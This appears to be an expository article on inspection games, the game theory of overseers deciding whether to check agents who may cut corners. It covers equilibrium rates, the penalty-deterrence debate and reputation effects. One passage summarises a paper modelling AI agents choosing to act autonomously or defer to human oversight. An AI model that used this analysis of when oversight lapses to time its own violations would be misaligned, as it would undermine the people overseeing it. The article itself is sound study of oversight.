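# Mixed-strategy equilibria between an overseer and an agent when neither can commit

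## The overseer, the agent and the checking game

An inspection game is a mathematical model of a situation in which one party ought to follow a rule or meet a standard but has some reason not to, and a second party can find out only by spending resources on a check. It belongs to game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In the foreword to *Inspection Games over Time* (2020), by Avenhaus and Krieger, the game theorist Akira Okada lists ticket inspection on trains, traffic control on roads and customs checks at airports among the everyday cases. A more serious case is the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors verify that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. If neither party can bind itself in advance, often no pair of fixed choices is stable. In the only equilibrium, both parties then choose at random, with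 one checking some of the time and the other sometimes breaking the rule.

Suppose an analyst prepares a page of figures for a client and his manager signs it off. He can trace every number to its source, or he can adjust last quarter's page by eye and save two hours. The finished page looks the same either way. The manager can spend an hour reworking the figures, or she can sign the page without checking it. If she signs a bad page, the client finds the mistakes and she loses half a working day fixing them. If she reworks a bad page, she corrects it before it goes out, and the analyst gets a warning that he would have given up ten hours of his own time to avoid.

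The analyst's fault rate depends on how often he expects his manager to check his work, whereas a machine that spoils one bolt in fifty does so whether or not anybody tests the bolts. A factory can therefore take its fault rate as given when it works out how many bolts to test. Avenhaus and Krieger make the same distinction, leaving quality control outside their subject because it involves no adversary who acts strategically.

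### The payoff table

The checking game keeps two players from this story. The *agent* does the work, either carefully or by cutting corners. The *overseer* wants accurate work, and either checks it or trusts it. (The overseer is also called the inspector, principal, auditor or judge, and the agent is also called the inspectee, expert or solver.) Each outcome gives each player a *payoff*, a number that measures how much the player likes that outcome.

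Four quantities determine all the payoffs. An agent who cuts corners gains g = 2, and loses p = 10 if the overseer checks. An agent who works carefully gets 0. The overseer loses k = 1 by checking, but a check averts a harm of r = 4 if the agent cut corners.

| | Overseer trusts | Overseer checks |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent works carefully** | agent 0, overseer 0 | agent 0, overseer −1 |
| **Agent cuts corners** | agent 2, overseer −4 | agent −8, overseer −1 |

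The −8 is g − p, because the analyst keeps the two hours he saved and then suffers the penalty of ten. The overseer's −1 appears twice because every check lowers the overseer's payoff by 1, whatever it finds, and a check on bad work removes all the harm. This generously assumes that checks make no errors. Real checks miss bad work and sometimes flag good work as bad, and many of the models that Avenhaus and Krieger collect allow for one or both of these errors.

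Nothing hangs on these particular numbers. Turocy and von Stengel (2003), in *Game Theory*, use the case of a software vendor who can inspect whether a customer is keeping to the terms of a licence. Kolokoltsov and Yang (2015), in *Inspection games in a mean field setting*, print a table that they call the simplest two-player inspection game. Set side by side, with the agent's payoff first and the overseer's second, the three versions look like this:

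| Outcome | Checking game | Turocy and von Stengel | Kolokoltsov and Yang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful work, trust | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Careful work, check | 0, −1 | 0, −1 | 0, −1 |
| Corners cut, trust | 2, −4 | 10, −10 | 2, −2 |
| Corners cut, check | −8, −1 | −90, −6 | −1, 1 |

The versions differ in how the overseer fares after catching someone. Kolokoltsov and Yang's inspector has a net gain, Turocy and von Stengel's vendor still loses 6 because of the hassle, and the overseer in the checking game loses only the resources used for the check. The order of preference is the same in all three. The agent prefers to comply if it expects a check and not to comply if it expects to be trusted, while the overseer prefers to check bad work but not good work.

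This order needs the penalty to exceed the gain (p > g) and the harm to exceed the overseer's loss from making a check (r > k). If that loss were 5, it would exceed the harm a check could avert, so the overseer would always trust the agent and the agent would always cut corners. If the penalty were only 1, the agent would cut corners even if inspection were certain.

Hours made the example easy to picture, but payoffs need not be hours or money. As Turocy and von Stengel explain, a payoff also reflects the player's attitude to risk. An analyst who dreads a warning out of proportion to its practical consequences has a larger p, and the right p is the one that matches the gambles he would accept. The scale is also arbitrary. Doubling all of the agent's payoffs, or adding 5 to each, leaves the preferences they represent unchanged, just as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit leaves the temperature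 unchanged. The agent's 2 and the overseer's −4 are therefore not on a common scale, and adding them to find the combined effect of a bad page would be meaningless without some further assumption.

### Strategies, best responses and equilibrium

A *pure strategy* is a fixed choice. The agent's two pure strategies are "work carefully" and "cut corners", and the overseer's are "check" and "trust". A *mixed strategy* is a choice made at random with set probabilities. The checking rate, y, is the probability that the overseer checks, and the violation rate, x, is the probability that the agent cuts corners. A manager who rolls a die out of the analyst's sight, and reworks the page only on a six, is playing a mixed strategy with a checking rate of one in six. A pure strategy is the special case in which the rate is 0 or 1.

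Once somebody randomises, the outcome is uncertain, and the players have to compare averages. The *expected payoff* of a choice is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. If the overseer checks half the time, cutting corners brings the agent

0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−8) = −3,

which is worse than the 0 from careful work. If the overseer checks one time in ten, the same sum gives 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−8) = 1, and cutting corners is now the better choice. For any checking rate the agent can expect g − yp from cutting corners. The overseer's sums are simpler, because a check costs 1 whatever the agent does. Trusting an agent who cuts corners one time in ten costs 0.4 on average, so trust is cheaper than a check. Trusting an agent who does it half the time costs 2, and the check is the bargain.

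A *best response* is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. The agent's best response is to work carefully if the overseer checks half the time, but to cut corners if the overseer checks one time in ten.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies, each of which is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The outcome the overseer would most like, careful work under trust, is not an equilibrium. The overseer has no reason to change, since against careful work trusting gives a payoff of 0 and checking gives −1. But the agent would gain by changing, since against trust careful work gives a payoff of 0 and cutting corners gives 2.

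In the earlier version of the game where checking takes 5 from the overseer's payoff, "cut corners, trust" is a Nash equilibrium. If the overseer trusts, the agent gets 2 from cutting corners and 0 from taking care. If the agent cuts corners, the overseer loses 4 by trusting and 5 by checking. Neither gains by switching alone, which is all the definition requires. The outcome is still bad for the overseer. An equilibrium can leave one or both players worse off than some other outcome would.

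The concept is named after the mathematician John Nash. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players, each with finitely many pure strategies, has at least one such equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies. The checking game has two players with two pure strategies each, so the theorem applies. Its equilibrium is mixed, with x = 1/4 and y = 1/5.

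The theorem covers games that earlier theory did not. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose 1944 book founded the field, had worked out two-player *zero-sum* games, in which whatever one player wins the other loses. The checking game is not zero-sum, because when the manager reworks a page that was already sound, she loses an hour and the analyst gains nothing.

### From arms control to auditing

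Inspection games began during the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union wanted ways to monitor their arms agreements. Kolokoltsov and Yang trace the first models to Melvin Dresher in 1962 and Harold Kuhn in 1963. In the RAND Corporation memorandum *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) assumed that an inspector may examine only a fixed number of items or events. These might be items from an assembly line, under a treaty limiting military production, or tremors that could come from earthquakes or bombs, under a ban on nuclear tests.

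The smallest interesting case has two days and one inspection. In *On the Inspection Game*, Ferguson and Melolidakis retell Dresher's problem with a customs inspector and a smuggler who can make one attempt and who learns of each inspection as it happens. In one of the two variants that Dresher solved, the inspector scores 1 for catching the smuggler, 0 if the smuggler gets through, and a half if the smuggler never tries. If the inspector checks on the first day and finds nothing, no inspection is left and the smuggler can cross freely on the second. An inspector who waits risks missing the smuggler on the first day, but if the smuggler waits too, the inspector can guard the second day and the smuggler does best not to try. Each would therefore benefit from knowing the other's plan for the first day.

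Dresher's inspector has a limited number of visits, whereas the overseer in the checking game can always check again but loses some payoff each time. The effect is similar, because checking someone who is behaving well wastes a visit in Dresher's game and some payoff in the checking game.

Dresher's game was zero-sum. In 1966, Michael Maschler dropped that restriction and let the two sides' interests overlap. He also allowed the inspector, but not the other side, to announce a mixed strategy before play begins. Ferguson and Melolidakis find this reasonable for arms control. That seems right, since an inspectorate can publish how often it will visit, but a government would not disclose how often it plans to cheat.

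The model then spread to other fields. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys its uses in auditing and accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance. For taxes, Kolokoltsov and Yang cite work by Greenberg in 1984 and by Alm and McKee in 2004. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) adds fare evasion and homeland security. The model also applies to traffic policing, where drivers speed when they expect no patrol.

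### What it means that neither side can commit

Unlike the overseer in the checking game, Maschler's inspector has the power of *commitment*, which means that he can fix a strategy in advance, have the other side know it, and carry it out even when it is no longer in his interest. Von Stengel calls this power "inspector leadership" when the inspector has it, and shows that it raises the inspector's payoff. When neither side can commit, each player acts independently, "without collaboration or communication", as Nash (1951) assumes in *Non-Cooperative Games*.

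Each player chooses without knowing the other's choice. Game theorists call such choices simultaneous even if they happen on different days, as when the analyst finishes his page on Thursday and the manager decides on Friday whether to rework it. If the manager could watch the analyst at his desk, or if he could see an hour blocked out in her calendar for reworking his figures, they would be playing a different game.

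Neither player can commit by announcing a choice in advance. Suppose the manager says on Monday that she will rework every figure. If the analyst believed her, he would work carefully, since a payoff of 0 is better than −8. But on Friday she would then have every reason to think the page was sound. Reworking it would take an hour and prevent nothing, so she would sign without checking. The analyst can work this out on Monday, so he has no reason to believe her. The manager has no reason to believe a promise from him to be careful either, because if she relied on it and signed without checking, he could save two hours by breaking it.

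Promising to check at random does not help the overseer. Suppose she says she will roll a die in private and rework the page if she rolls a six. If the promise had made the analyst careful, reworking the page would waste an hour, so the overseer would ignore a six. A mixed strategy can therefore last in the checking game only if the overseer is willing to follow it when she decides whether to check, without a promise that binds her.

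The same problem arises without an inspector. Turocy and von Stengel describe an internet provider who can offer high or low quality and a customer who decides whether to sign up. If the provider offers high quality and the customer signs up, each gets a payoff of 2. But low quality is cheaper to supply, and the contract cannot specify quality in a way that anyone could verify, so the provider would be tempted to break a promise of high quality. The customer foresees this and doesn't sign up, and each gets 1. If the provider instead chooses first, and the customer can see the choice and knows it is irreversible, the provider picks high quality, the customer signs up, and both get 2, even though the payoffs for each outcome are the same as before.

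Offices and governments have ways to commit to checking. A firm could use software that picks pages at random and blocks their release until somebody has reworked them, and a statute could fix the number of audits a tax authority carries out. The checking game describes overseers who have no such mechanism, or whose mechanism an insider can quietly override.

The checking game does include one commitment, which is that the penalty follows a successful check automatically. Once the manager has found the bad figures, the analyst loses his 10, and the manager doesn't have to decide whether a warning is still worth the unpleasantness of giving it. If punishing were a separate decision and left the overseer worse off, she could back down at that point too, and the agent would have to guess whether she would punish as well as whether she would check.

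## Why no fixed choice holds, and how indifference sets the rates

The analyst won't keep working carefully if the manager trusts him, because he gains by cutting corners. Once he cuts corners, she has a reason to check, and if she checks, he would rather be careful. She then has no reason to keep checking, so she goes back to trusting him and the cycle repeats.

| Outcome | Who would rather change | That player's payoff, before and after |
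|---|---|---|
| Careful work, trust | agent, by cutting corners | 0 → 2 |
| Corners cut, trust | overseer, by checking | −4 → −1 |
| Corners cut, check | agent, by working carefully | −8 → 0 |
| Careful work, check | overseer, by trusting | −1 → 0 |

Every outcome leaves one player wanting to change, so no pair of pure strategies is a Nash equilibrium. The political scientist George Tsebelis describes the same cycle for motorists who may speed and police who may enforce the limit. His paper, *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (Tsebelis, 1989), started a long dispute about penalties, described below. The cycle is a way of testing the four outcomes one at a time. The players don't move through it, because each chooses only once.

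In any equilibrium, both the manager and the analyst must randomise. If the manager sticks to one choice, the analyst has a single best response, and the manager would then rather make her other choice. The same reasoning rules out an equilibrium in which only the manager randomises.

### The two indifference conditions

A player will randomise only between choices that have the same expected payoff. If checking had a higher expected payoff than trusting, the manager would check every time. Setting a player's two expected payoffs equal gives an equation called an *indifference condition*, and the textbook chapter *Mixed and Continuous Strategies* (Rasmusen, 2005) calls this technique the payoff-equating method.

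Take the overseer first. If the agent cuts corners with probability x, trusting loses her rx on average, while a check loses her k. The two are equal when

rx = k, which gives x* = k/r = 1/4 = 0.25.

The asterisk marks an equilibrium value. The agent gets 0 from careful work and expects g − yp from cutting corners. These are equal when

g − yp = 0, which gives y* = g/p = 2/10 = 0.2.

No other pair of rates is an equilibrium. At a checking rate of 0.3, cutting corners is worth 2 − 3 = −1, so the agent is always careful and the overseer has no reason to check. At a rate of 0.1, the agent always cuts corners and the overseer would want to check every page. The agent is willing to mix only when the checking rate is 0.2, and the overseer is willing to mix only when the agent's rate is 0.25.

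Each player's rate depends on the other's payoffs. The overseer's indifference condition contains only her own payoffs, k and r, but it determines the agent's violation rate. The agent's condition contains only his payoffs, g and p, and determines her checking rate. So how often the analyst cuts corners depends on the hour the manager spends checking and the half day she loses over a bad page, while how often she checks depends on the two hours he saves and how much he dreads a warning. Her own payoffs give her no reason to choose a checking rate of 0.2 over any other, since at x = 0.25 she does equally well whether or not she checks.

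In equilibrium, out of every 100 pages, the manager on average signs 60 sound pages unchecked and reworks 15 sound pages unnecessarily. She catches 5 bad pages, and the other 20 reach the client.

The same two equations give the rates for the tables compared with the checking game earlier. In Turocy and von Stengel's software example, the customer breaks the licence one time in five and the vendor inspects one time in ten. In Kolokoltsov and Yang's table, the violation rate is again 1/4, but the inspection rate is 2/3 because the penalty is small compared with the gain from a violation.

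These rates depend only on the difference in payoff between a player's two choices. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) uses the same letters and reaches the same formulas, k/r and g/p, although its inspector's payoffs differ from the manager's. There, r is a reward for catching a criminal, and an undetected crime does the inspector no harm. In both versions, checking a violator instead of ignoring him improves the inspector's payoff by r − k, and checking an innocent person worsens it by k, so the equilibrium rates are the same. However, Ishikawa and Fontanari's inspector expects a payoff of 0 in equilibrium, while the overseer in the checking game expects −1.

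### What moves when a payoff moves

| Change | Violation rate x* | Checking rate y* | Overseer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.2 | −1 |
| Penalty doubles (p = 20) | 0.25 | 0.1 | −1 |
| Gain from cutting corners doubles (g = 4) | 0.25 | 0.4 | −1 |
| Loss from a check halves (k = 0.5) | 0.125 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Harm doubles (r = 8) | 0.125 | 0.2 | −1 |

Doubling the penalty halves the checking rate and leaves the violation rate unchanged. Reducing violations requires changing the manager's payoffs, for instance by giving her a tool that reworks a page in half an hour. The analyst then cuts corners half as often, even though his own situation is the same and the manager checks no more often.

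Rewarding good behaviour reduces violations no more than punishing bad behaviour does. If the firm pays the analyst a bonus worth 1 for every careful page, his indifference condition becomes g − yp = 1. The checking rate falls to 0.1, but the violation rate stays at a quarter. Tsebelis proves this result in general for welfare policies meant to make crime less attractive.

He also suggests that the people at the top of an organisation will raise rewards and penalties anyway, to save on monitoring. In the checking game, the overseer gains nothing from that saving. Before the penalty doubles, she loses 0.2 per page on checks and 0.8 on bad pages she misses. Afterwards she loses 0.1 on checks and 0.9 on missed bad pages, so the total is still 1. A firm might have some other reason to want fewer checks, but we would then need to add that reason to the payoffs and work out the equilibrium again.

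### No better than checking everything

The overseer's expected payoff in equilibrium is −1, and she could guarantee herself the same payoff by checking every page, without having to predict what the agent will do. The agent's equilibrium payoff is 0, which he could likewise guarantee by working carefully.

Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler drew attention to this kind of case in 1972, in *Some Thoughts on the Minimax Principle*. A *maximin* strategy is one that secures the best guaranteed payoff. If the equilibrium gives a player no more than the maximin strategy does, it isn't obvious why a cautious player should risk playing it. A manager who checks one page in five has an expected payoff of −1 only if the analyst cuts corners a quarter of the time. If he cuts corners every time, her expected payoff is −3.4, whereas checking everything would still have given her −1.

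Manfred Holler showed in 1990 that the coincidence is common. In games with two players and two choices each, equilibrium and maximin payoffs are equal whenever both kinds of strategy are mixed. (In the checking game the maximin strategies happen to be pure, and the payoffs agree anyway.)

Always checking is the overseer's safe strategy, but it can't be part of an equilibrium because it isn't a best response to the careful work it would produce. The strategy she plays in equilibrium exposes her to a worse outcome than always checking would. Game theory gives her no decisive reason to prefer either strategy in a single encounter with a stranger, which weakens the claim that real overseers will randomise at the equilibrium rate.

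### Checks that miss bad work

Up to now every check has found whatever was wrong. Let d be the probability that a check on bad work detects it. When a check misses, the overseer has lost k and still suffers the harm, and the agent escapes the penalty. Her expected loss from checking is now k + (1 − d)rx, against rx from trusting, and the agent expects g − dyp from cutting corners. The indifference conditions give

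x* = k/(dr) and y* = g/(dp).

When checks catch four bad pages in five, the violation rate rises from 0.25 to 0.3125 and the checking rate from 0.2 to 0.25. When they catch half, the rates are 0.5 and 0.4. Worse checks therefore go with more violations and more checking. Someone comparing offices without knowing the quality of their checks could easily conclude that checking encourages bad work.

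Imperfect checks also break the tie between the equilibrium and the safe strategy of checking everything. At d = 0.8, the overseer expects −1.25 in equilibrium. Checking everything guarantees her an expected payoff of only −1.8, down from −1 with perfect checks, because if the agent always cuts corners, she loses 1 on each check and an average of 0.8 on the bad work it misses.

Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, solve a game with missed violations and note that other models also include false alarms. To add false alarms, suppose a check wrongly condemns careful work with probability a, and the agent then suffers the full penalty. He is deterred by how much careful work lowers his chance of being penalised, so the checking rate becomes g/((d − a)p). With d = 0.8 and a = 0.1 it is 2/7, or about 0.29. If false alarms don't affect the overseer's payoff,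 the violation rate doesn't change, but the agent's expected payoff is now about −0.29 even when he is careful.

### When a pure equilibrium returns

The cycle of best responses breaks in the two cases described earlier, when checks cost too much to be worth making and when penalties are too weak to deter the agent. With imperfect checks, the first happens when k is at least dr and the second when dp is at most g. If penalties are too weak but checks are worth their cost, the overseer checks everything and corrects what she finds.

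With the payoffs used here, a check is worth making only if it catches more than a quarter of bad work, and the threat of a check deters the agent only if it catches more than a fifth. So if the checks gradually got worse, the overseer would stop making them while they could still, in principle, deter the agent. Just before that point, with d slightly above 0.25, nearly every page would be bad.

Weak penalties have a slightly different effect in economic sanctions, which Tsebelis treats as a version of his police game. If a sanction hurts the target country less than its policy benefits it, he expects the country to keep the policy and the other side to impose no sanction. In the checking game, the overseer keeps checking even when penalties are weak because a check repairs bad work, whereas a sanction that doesn't change the policy has no such benefit.

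The circle can also break if the two players want similar enough things. Suppose the analyst has to spend three hours helping with repairs whenever a bad page reaches the client. Cutting corners under trust now leaves him with 2 − 3 = −1, so he works carefully without being watched. The manager can then trust him, and her preferred outcome becomes an equilibrium.

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models AI supervision when interests are aligned in roughly this sense. At each step, an AI agent chooses either to act on its own ("play") or to defer ("ask"), while a human chooses to "trust" or to "oversee". They choose at the same time, as in the checking game. But the analyst in that game cannot refuse a check, whereas here human oversight takes effect only if the agent has asked for it, so an agent that plays cannot be stopped.

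Their main assumption is that the game is a *potential game*. This means that a single function, the potential, changes by the same amount as a player's expected payoff whenever that player alone changes strategy. Each improvement a player makes this way therefore raises the potential. In a game with finitely many pure strategies, the potential can't keep rising forever, so the players must reach a point where neither can improve, which is a pure equilibrium.

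The checking game fails this test. The gains around the circle are 2 for the agent, 3 for the overseer, 8 for the agent and 1 for the overseer. A potential would therefore have to rise by 14 and still return to its starting value, which is impossible. Rescaling either player's payoffs doesn't help, because every step would still be a gain for the player who moves.

Under the potential-game assumption, Overman and Bayati prove that if the agent gains by acting more autonomously, the human cannot lose by it. The proof also needs an assumption about the burden of asking, because part of the human's payoff depends on the agent's behaviour but lies outside the potential. A second theorem covers a version in which the agent and human share one reward, with deductions for safety violations, asking and overseeing. In this version, one of the strategy pairs that avoid violations needs the least oversight,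 and neither side can gain by switching from it to another safe strategy.

One test of the idea used a simulated grid where the agent's pretrained route crossed lava. The simulated human knew nothing about the goal and intervened by picking at random among the moves that avoided the lava. After both had learned, the agent asked the human when it was near the lava, the human oversaw it there, and the agent finished its task with no violations. In a second test, two language models playing the agent and the human learned similar habits on tasks involving software tools, and violations fell.

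How widely this applies to overseers depends on where the potential comes from. Overman and Bayati present it as a specification that a designer should meet when setting the rewards, and don't claim that it arises naturally. A manager who could redesign the analyst's rewards until he cared about the client as much as she does wouldn't have a checking problem. The theorems are useful to someone who controls the rewards, but they don't address what to do about an agent whose interests stay opposed to the overseer's.

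### Do penalties deter?

The result that a bigger penalty doesn't change the violation rate contradicts common sense and much of economics. In Gary Becker's account of crime, a driver weighs the time saved by speeding against the fine and the chance of meeting a patrol, so a higher fine means less speeding. Tsebelis objects that this treats the chance of meeting a patrol as independent of how drivers behave, like the chance of rain, when in fact the police have less reason to patrol a road where nobody speeds. He calls this mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who could treat his island as nature alone until he found another person's footprint.

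He accepts that a higher fine will reduce speeding at first. The police then notice that drivers are behaving and cut back their patrols, drivers notice the cutback, and speeding returns to its old level. His claim is therefore about the long-run level of speeding. If the police take years to change their patrols, a higher fine could reduce speeding for years. Whether play reaches the equilibrium at all is a separate question.

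As evidence, Tsebelis cites a 1978 review by Daniel Nagin for the US National Academy of Sciences, which found the research too weak to confirm that penalties deter. This is thin support, because studies that cannot detect an effect are compatible with either no effect or a fair-sized one. Tsebelis also mentions that legal systems tend to become harsher when crime rises, which would make the data misleading. Experimenters can avoid that problem in the laboratory by setting the penalties themselves.

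*Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990) contains two critiques of the set-up and Tsebelis's defence of it. William Bianco objects that the game should be repeated, and repetition does make a difference. Suppose the manager always learns afterwards which pages were bad, and she and the agent expect to work together for a long time. They could settle on an arrangement where she never checks and he cuts corners on one page in ten, with both returning to the one-shot equilibrium if either oversteps. He averages 0.2 a page instead of 0, and she averages −0.4 instead of −1. If both are patient enough, neither gains by breaking the arrangement, and the violation rate is 0.1 instead of k/r.

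Peter Ordeshook objected that two players are too few and accused Tsebelis of technical errors. Tsebelis's 1989 article is certainly wrong to claim that any two-player game without a pure equilibrium has exactly one mixed equilibrium. This is true of games like the checking game, but it can fail in larger ones. Suppose two people each choose one of two rooms and one side of a coin. If they pick different rooms, both get nothing. If they pick the same room, each gets 10, and the first player also wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. There is no pure equilibrium, because the loser always wants to turn the coin over. But there is a mixed equilibrium in which both pick the first room and randomise which side of the coin they choose, and another in which they do the same in the second room. The mistake matters because Tsebelis relies on this claim to extend his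 argument to criminals who can choose among many crimes.

Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Crime and Punishment*, accept his case against treating opponents as nature, but find that the conclusion about penalties holds in some games and fails in others. They argue that whether it holds depends on how a player is linked to the other players, including those in a similar position.

*Endogenising Detection in an Asymmetric Penalties Corruption Game* (Spengler, 2012) shows how such a link can work in a later model of bribery, with a briber, an official who may or may not return the favour, and an inspector. In the equilibrium where all three randomise, the inspection rate has to keep the official indifferent. If the state punishes bribers more harshly, that rate can't fall to compensate them, so they stay willing to bribe only if the official is more likely to deliver. Officials therefore return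 favours more often, and although people offer fewer bribes, the number of completed corrupt deals rises. If the state instead punishes officials more harshly for returning favours, the inspection rate falls, officials deliver less often, and completed deals become rarer.

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992) challenge the result most directly in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*. They argue that it fails if the policy-maker moves first, and that even when the players move simultaneously, it holds only for discrete choices and sufficiently small changes in payoffs.

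All three conditions appear in the checking game. If a statute fixes the checking rate at 0.15, the agent faces a risk that doesn't respond to what he does. With a penalty of 10, he expects 0.5 from cutting corners and does it every time. With a penalty of 20, he expects −1 and never does it, as Becker would predict. Tsebelis claimed that his equilibrium also survives when the police move first, but in his argument they can change their minds after the public responds, so they haven't committed to anything.

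The size of the change matters because the circle exists only when the penalty exceeds the gain. Raising p from 1 to 10 takes the agent from cutting corners on every page to cutting them on a quarter of pages. Once the penalty exceeds the gain, raising it further, whether from 10 to 20 or from 20 to 200, doesn't change how often the agent cuts corners.

In the checking game, checks are discrete and the second costs as much as the first. Suppose instead that the overseer chooses how much to check on a continuous scale, and that each extra bit of checking costs more than the last, with a marginal cost of 5y at checking rate y. She checks up to the point where the marginal cost equals the harm averted, so 5y = rx. The agent's indifference condition still requires y = g/p = 0.2, so x = 0.25 as before. If the penalty doubles, the checking rate falls to 0.1, the marginal cost to 0.5, and the violation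 rate to 0.125. The larger penalty now deters violations because the marginal cost of checking falls when the overseer checks less, so fewer violations are needed to make checking worthwhile. Kolokoltsov and Yang also have an inspector who chooses an amount of effort, with each additional unit improving detection by less than the one before. This seems to describe most real inspectorates better than a choice between one full check and none.

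Penalties can also change the violation rate if they affect the overseer directly. In the game that Kolokoltsov and colleagues solve, the inspector keeps the fine. The violation rate is c/(λ(l + f)), where c is the cost of inspecting, λ the chance of detection, l the criminal profit and f the fine. If c = 1, l = 2 and λ = 0.8, raising the fine from 3 to 8 cuts the violation rate from 0.25 to 0.125. The rate still depends only on the inspector's payoffs, but the fine is now one of them. But if the manager hates giving warnings, especially severe ones, a harsher penalty makes checking less attractive to her and the violation rate goes up.

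If changing the agent's payoffs is the wrong approach, the obvious alternative is to reward inspectors. Tsebelis recommends changing the monitoring agency's payoffs, and this works in the checking game, where a bonus of 20 for every bad page the inspector catches would lower the violation rate to 1/24, or about 4 per cent. But Luciano Andreozzi's 2004 article is called *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime*, and Kolokoltsov and colleagues list him among those whose models let the inspector move first.

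In the checking game, a bonus for catching bad work could backfire if the overseer can commit to a checking rate. Without commitment, a bonus of 20 nearly eliminates bad work. If she commits to a rate of 0.2 or just above, she could keep the analyst careful for a loss of about 0.2 a page. But with the bonus, she would do better to commit to a rate slightly below 0.2. The analyst would then cut corners on every page, and she would average about 0.6 a page from the ones she caught.

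Tax researchers had reached a similar model before Tsebelis, as Spengler notes. In *The Tax Compliance Game* (1986), Michael Graetz, Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde divide taxpayers into those who always report honestly and those who will cheat if it pays. Having more honest people doesn't necessarily lower the overall rate of cheating. Consider an office with the checking game's numbers, where half of the analysts are always careful. The manager, who can't tell which analysts these are, is still indifferent only when a quarter of all pages are bad, so the others must cut corners on half their pages. If three quarters of the analysts are always careful, the rest cut corners on every page, and the overall rate is still a quarter.

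The rate of bad pages falls only when more than three quarters of the analysts are honest. If nine analysts in ten are always careful, a tenth of the pages are bad. This costs the manager an average of 0.4 a page, less than the 1 she would spend on a check, so she stops checking. The remaining analyst then cuts corners every time, and a larger penalty won't deter him because he is never checked.

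## When the agent's penalty is a loss of reputation

An analyst whose manager finds a mistake may care more about her lower opinion of him than about the warning. If some people in the office are always careful and others aren't, she learns something about which kind he is from each page she checks. The damage to his reputation when she finds a mistake then depends on how highly she thought of him before and how much bad work she expects from everyone else.

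To add this to the checking game, suppose that a share L of agents is *conscientious* and always works carefully. The others are *strategic* and choose as before. An agent's *reputation* is the probability observers assign to his being conscientious. It starts at L, and his payoff includes R times its final level. With R = 20, a fall from 0.5 to 0 lowers his payoff by 10, the same as the old penalty.

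The agent still gains g = 2 by cutting corners, and checking still lowers the overseer's payoff by k = 1. But cutting corners now produces an error with probability w = 0.5, while careful work never produces one. An error does harm of 8 unless a check catches it, so the average harm from cutting corners without a check is still 4. If the overseer doesn't check, nobody traces the harm to the agent. The violation rate x covers all agents, including the conscientious ones.

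### How a check changes a reputation

By Bayes' rule, the agent's new reputation is the share of conscientious agents among all agents who would have produced the result the overseer saw.

If the overseer doesn't check, the agent's reputation stays at L, because she chose whether to check before seeing the work. If she finds an error, it drops to 0, because only a strategic agent can make one. If she checks and finds nothing, it rises to L/(1 − wx). Suppose L = 0.5 and x = 0.25, and she checks 1,000 pages. Conscientious agents wrote 500 of them. Of the 250 bad pages, 125 contain an error, so 875 pages pass, and an agent whose page passes has a reputation of 500/875, or about 0.57.

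Some inspections are inconclusive, perhaps because the records are incomplete. *Reputation and Delegated Public Spending* (2025) includes such inspections in a model of public programmes. An inconclusive inspection leaves beliefs about the agent unchanged, as if nobody had inspected, so only the probability of a conclusive inspection affects the agent's incentives. This holds only if inconclusive results are equally likely whatever the agent did. The condition fails if an analyst can lose his working papers on purpose, because a missing file then damages his reputation.

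### The equilibrium

A check averts harm of 8wx on average, so the overseer is indifferent when

8wx = k, which gives x* = k/(8w) = 0.25.

Cutting corners raises the agent's chance of a detected error by yw. Such an error leaves him with a reputation of 0 instead of L/(1 − wx), so he is indifferent when

g = yw × RL/(1 − wx*), which gives y* = g(1 − wx*)/(wRL) = 0.175/L.

At L = 0.5 the checking rate is 0.35. Half of the agents are strategic, and they cut corners half the time.

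No pure equilibrium exists at L = 0.5. If the overseer trusts everyone, reputations never move, so every strategic agent cuts corners for the gain of 2. Half of all work is then bad, and a check would avert harm of 2 for a loss of 1, so she would rather check. If she checks everyone while all the strategic agents cut corners, an agent who passes has a reputation of 2/3. Careful work then gives a strategic agent 13.3, against 8.7 from cutting corners, so he would rather be careful. But if they are all careful, her checks find nothing and she would rather trust them. (In that last case nobody expects an error, and Bayes' rule gives no answer if one turns up. A reputation of 0 is still the natural assumption, since a conscientious agent couldn't have made it.)

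Nash's theorem doesn't directly apply to this game, because the agent's payoff depends on others' beliefs as well as their actions. We can still find an equilibrium at every value of L by solving the conditions case by case.

| Conscientious share, L | How often strategic agents cut corners | Violation rate, x | Checking rate, y | Overseer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | always | 0.10 | 0 | −0.4 |
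| 0.70 | 83% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −1 |
| 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.35 | −1 |
| 0.25 | 33% | 0.25 | 0.70 | −1 |
| 0.15 | 59% | 0.50 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.10 | always | 0.90 | 1 | −1 |

When L is above 0.75, the overseer checks nobody and every strategic agent cuts corners, as in the office where nine analysts in ten were honest. When L is between 0.175 and 0.75, both sides randomise at the rates derived above.

Just below L = 0.175, the formula for y* would exceed 1. The overseer can at most check every page, and agents have too little reputation to lose for that to hold the violation rate at 0.25. She checks everyone, and the violation rate rises until the agents are indifferent again. With y = 1, their condition becomes 1 − wx = wRL/g = 5L, so x = 2 − 10L. A higher violation rate restores the balance because passing a check improves an agent's reputation more when more of the other agents fail. At L = 1/9,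 all the strategic agents cut corners and the rate can't rise further. Both sides behave the same way at any lower L.

### Why a good reputation weakens oversight

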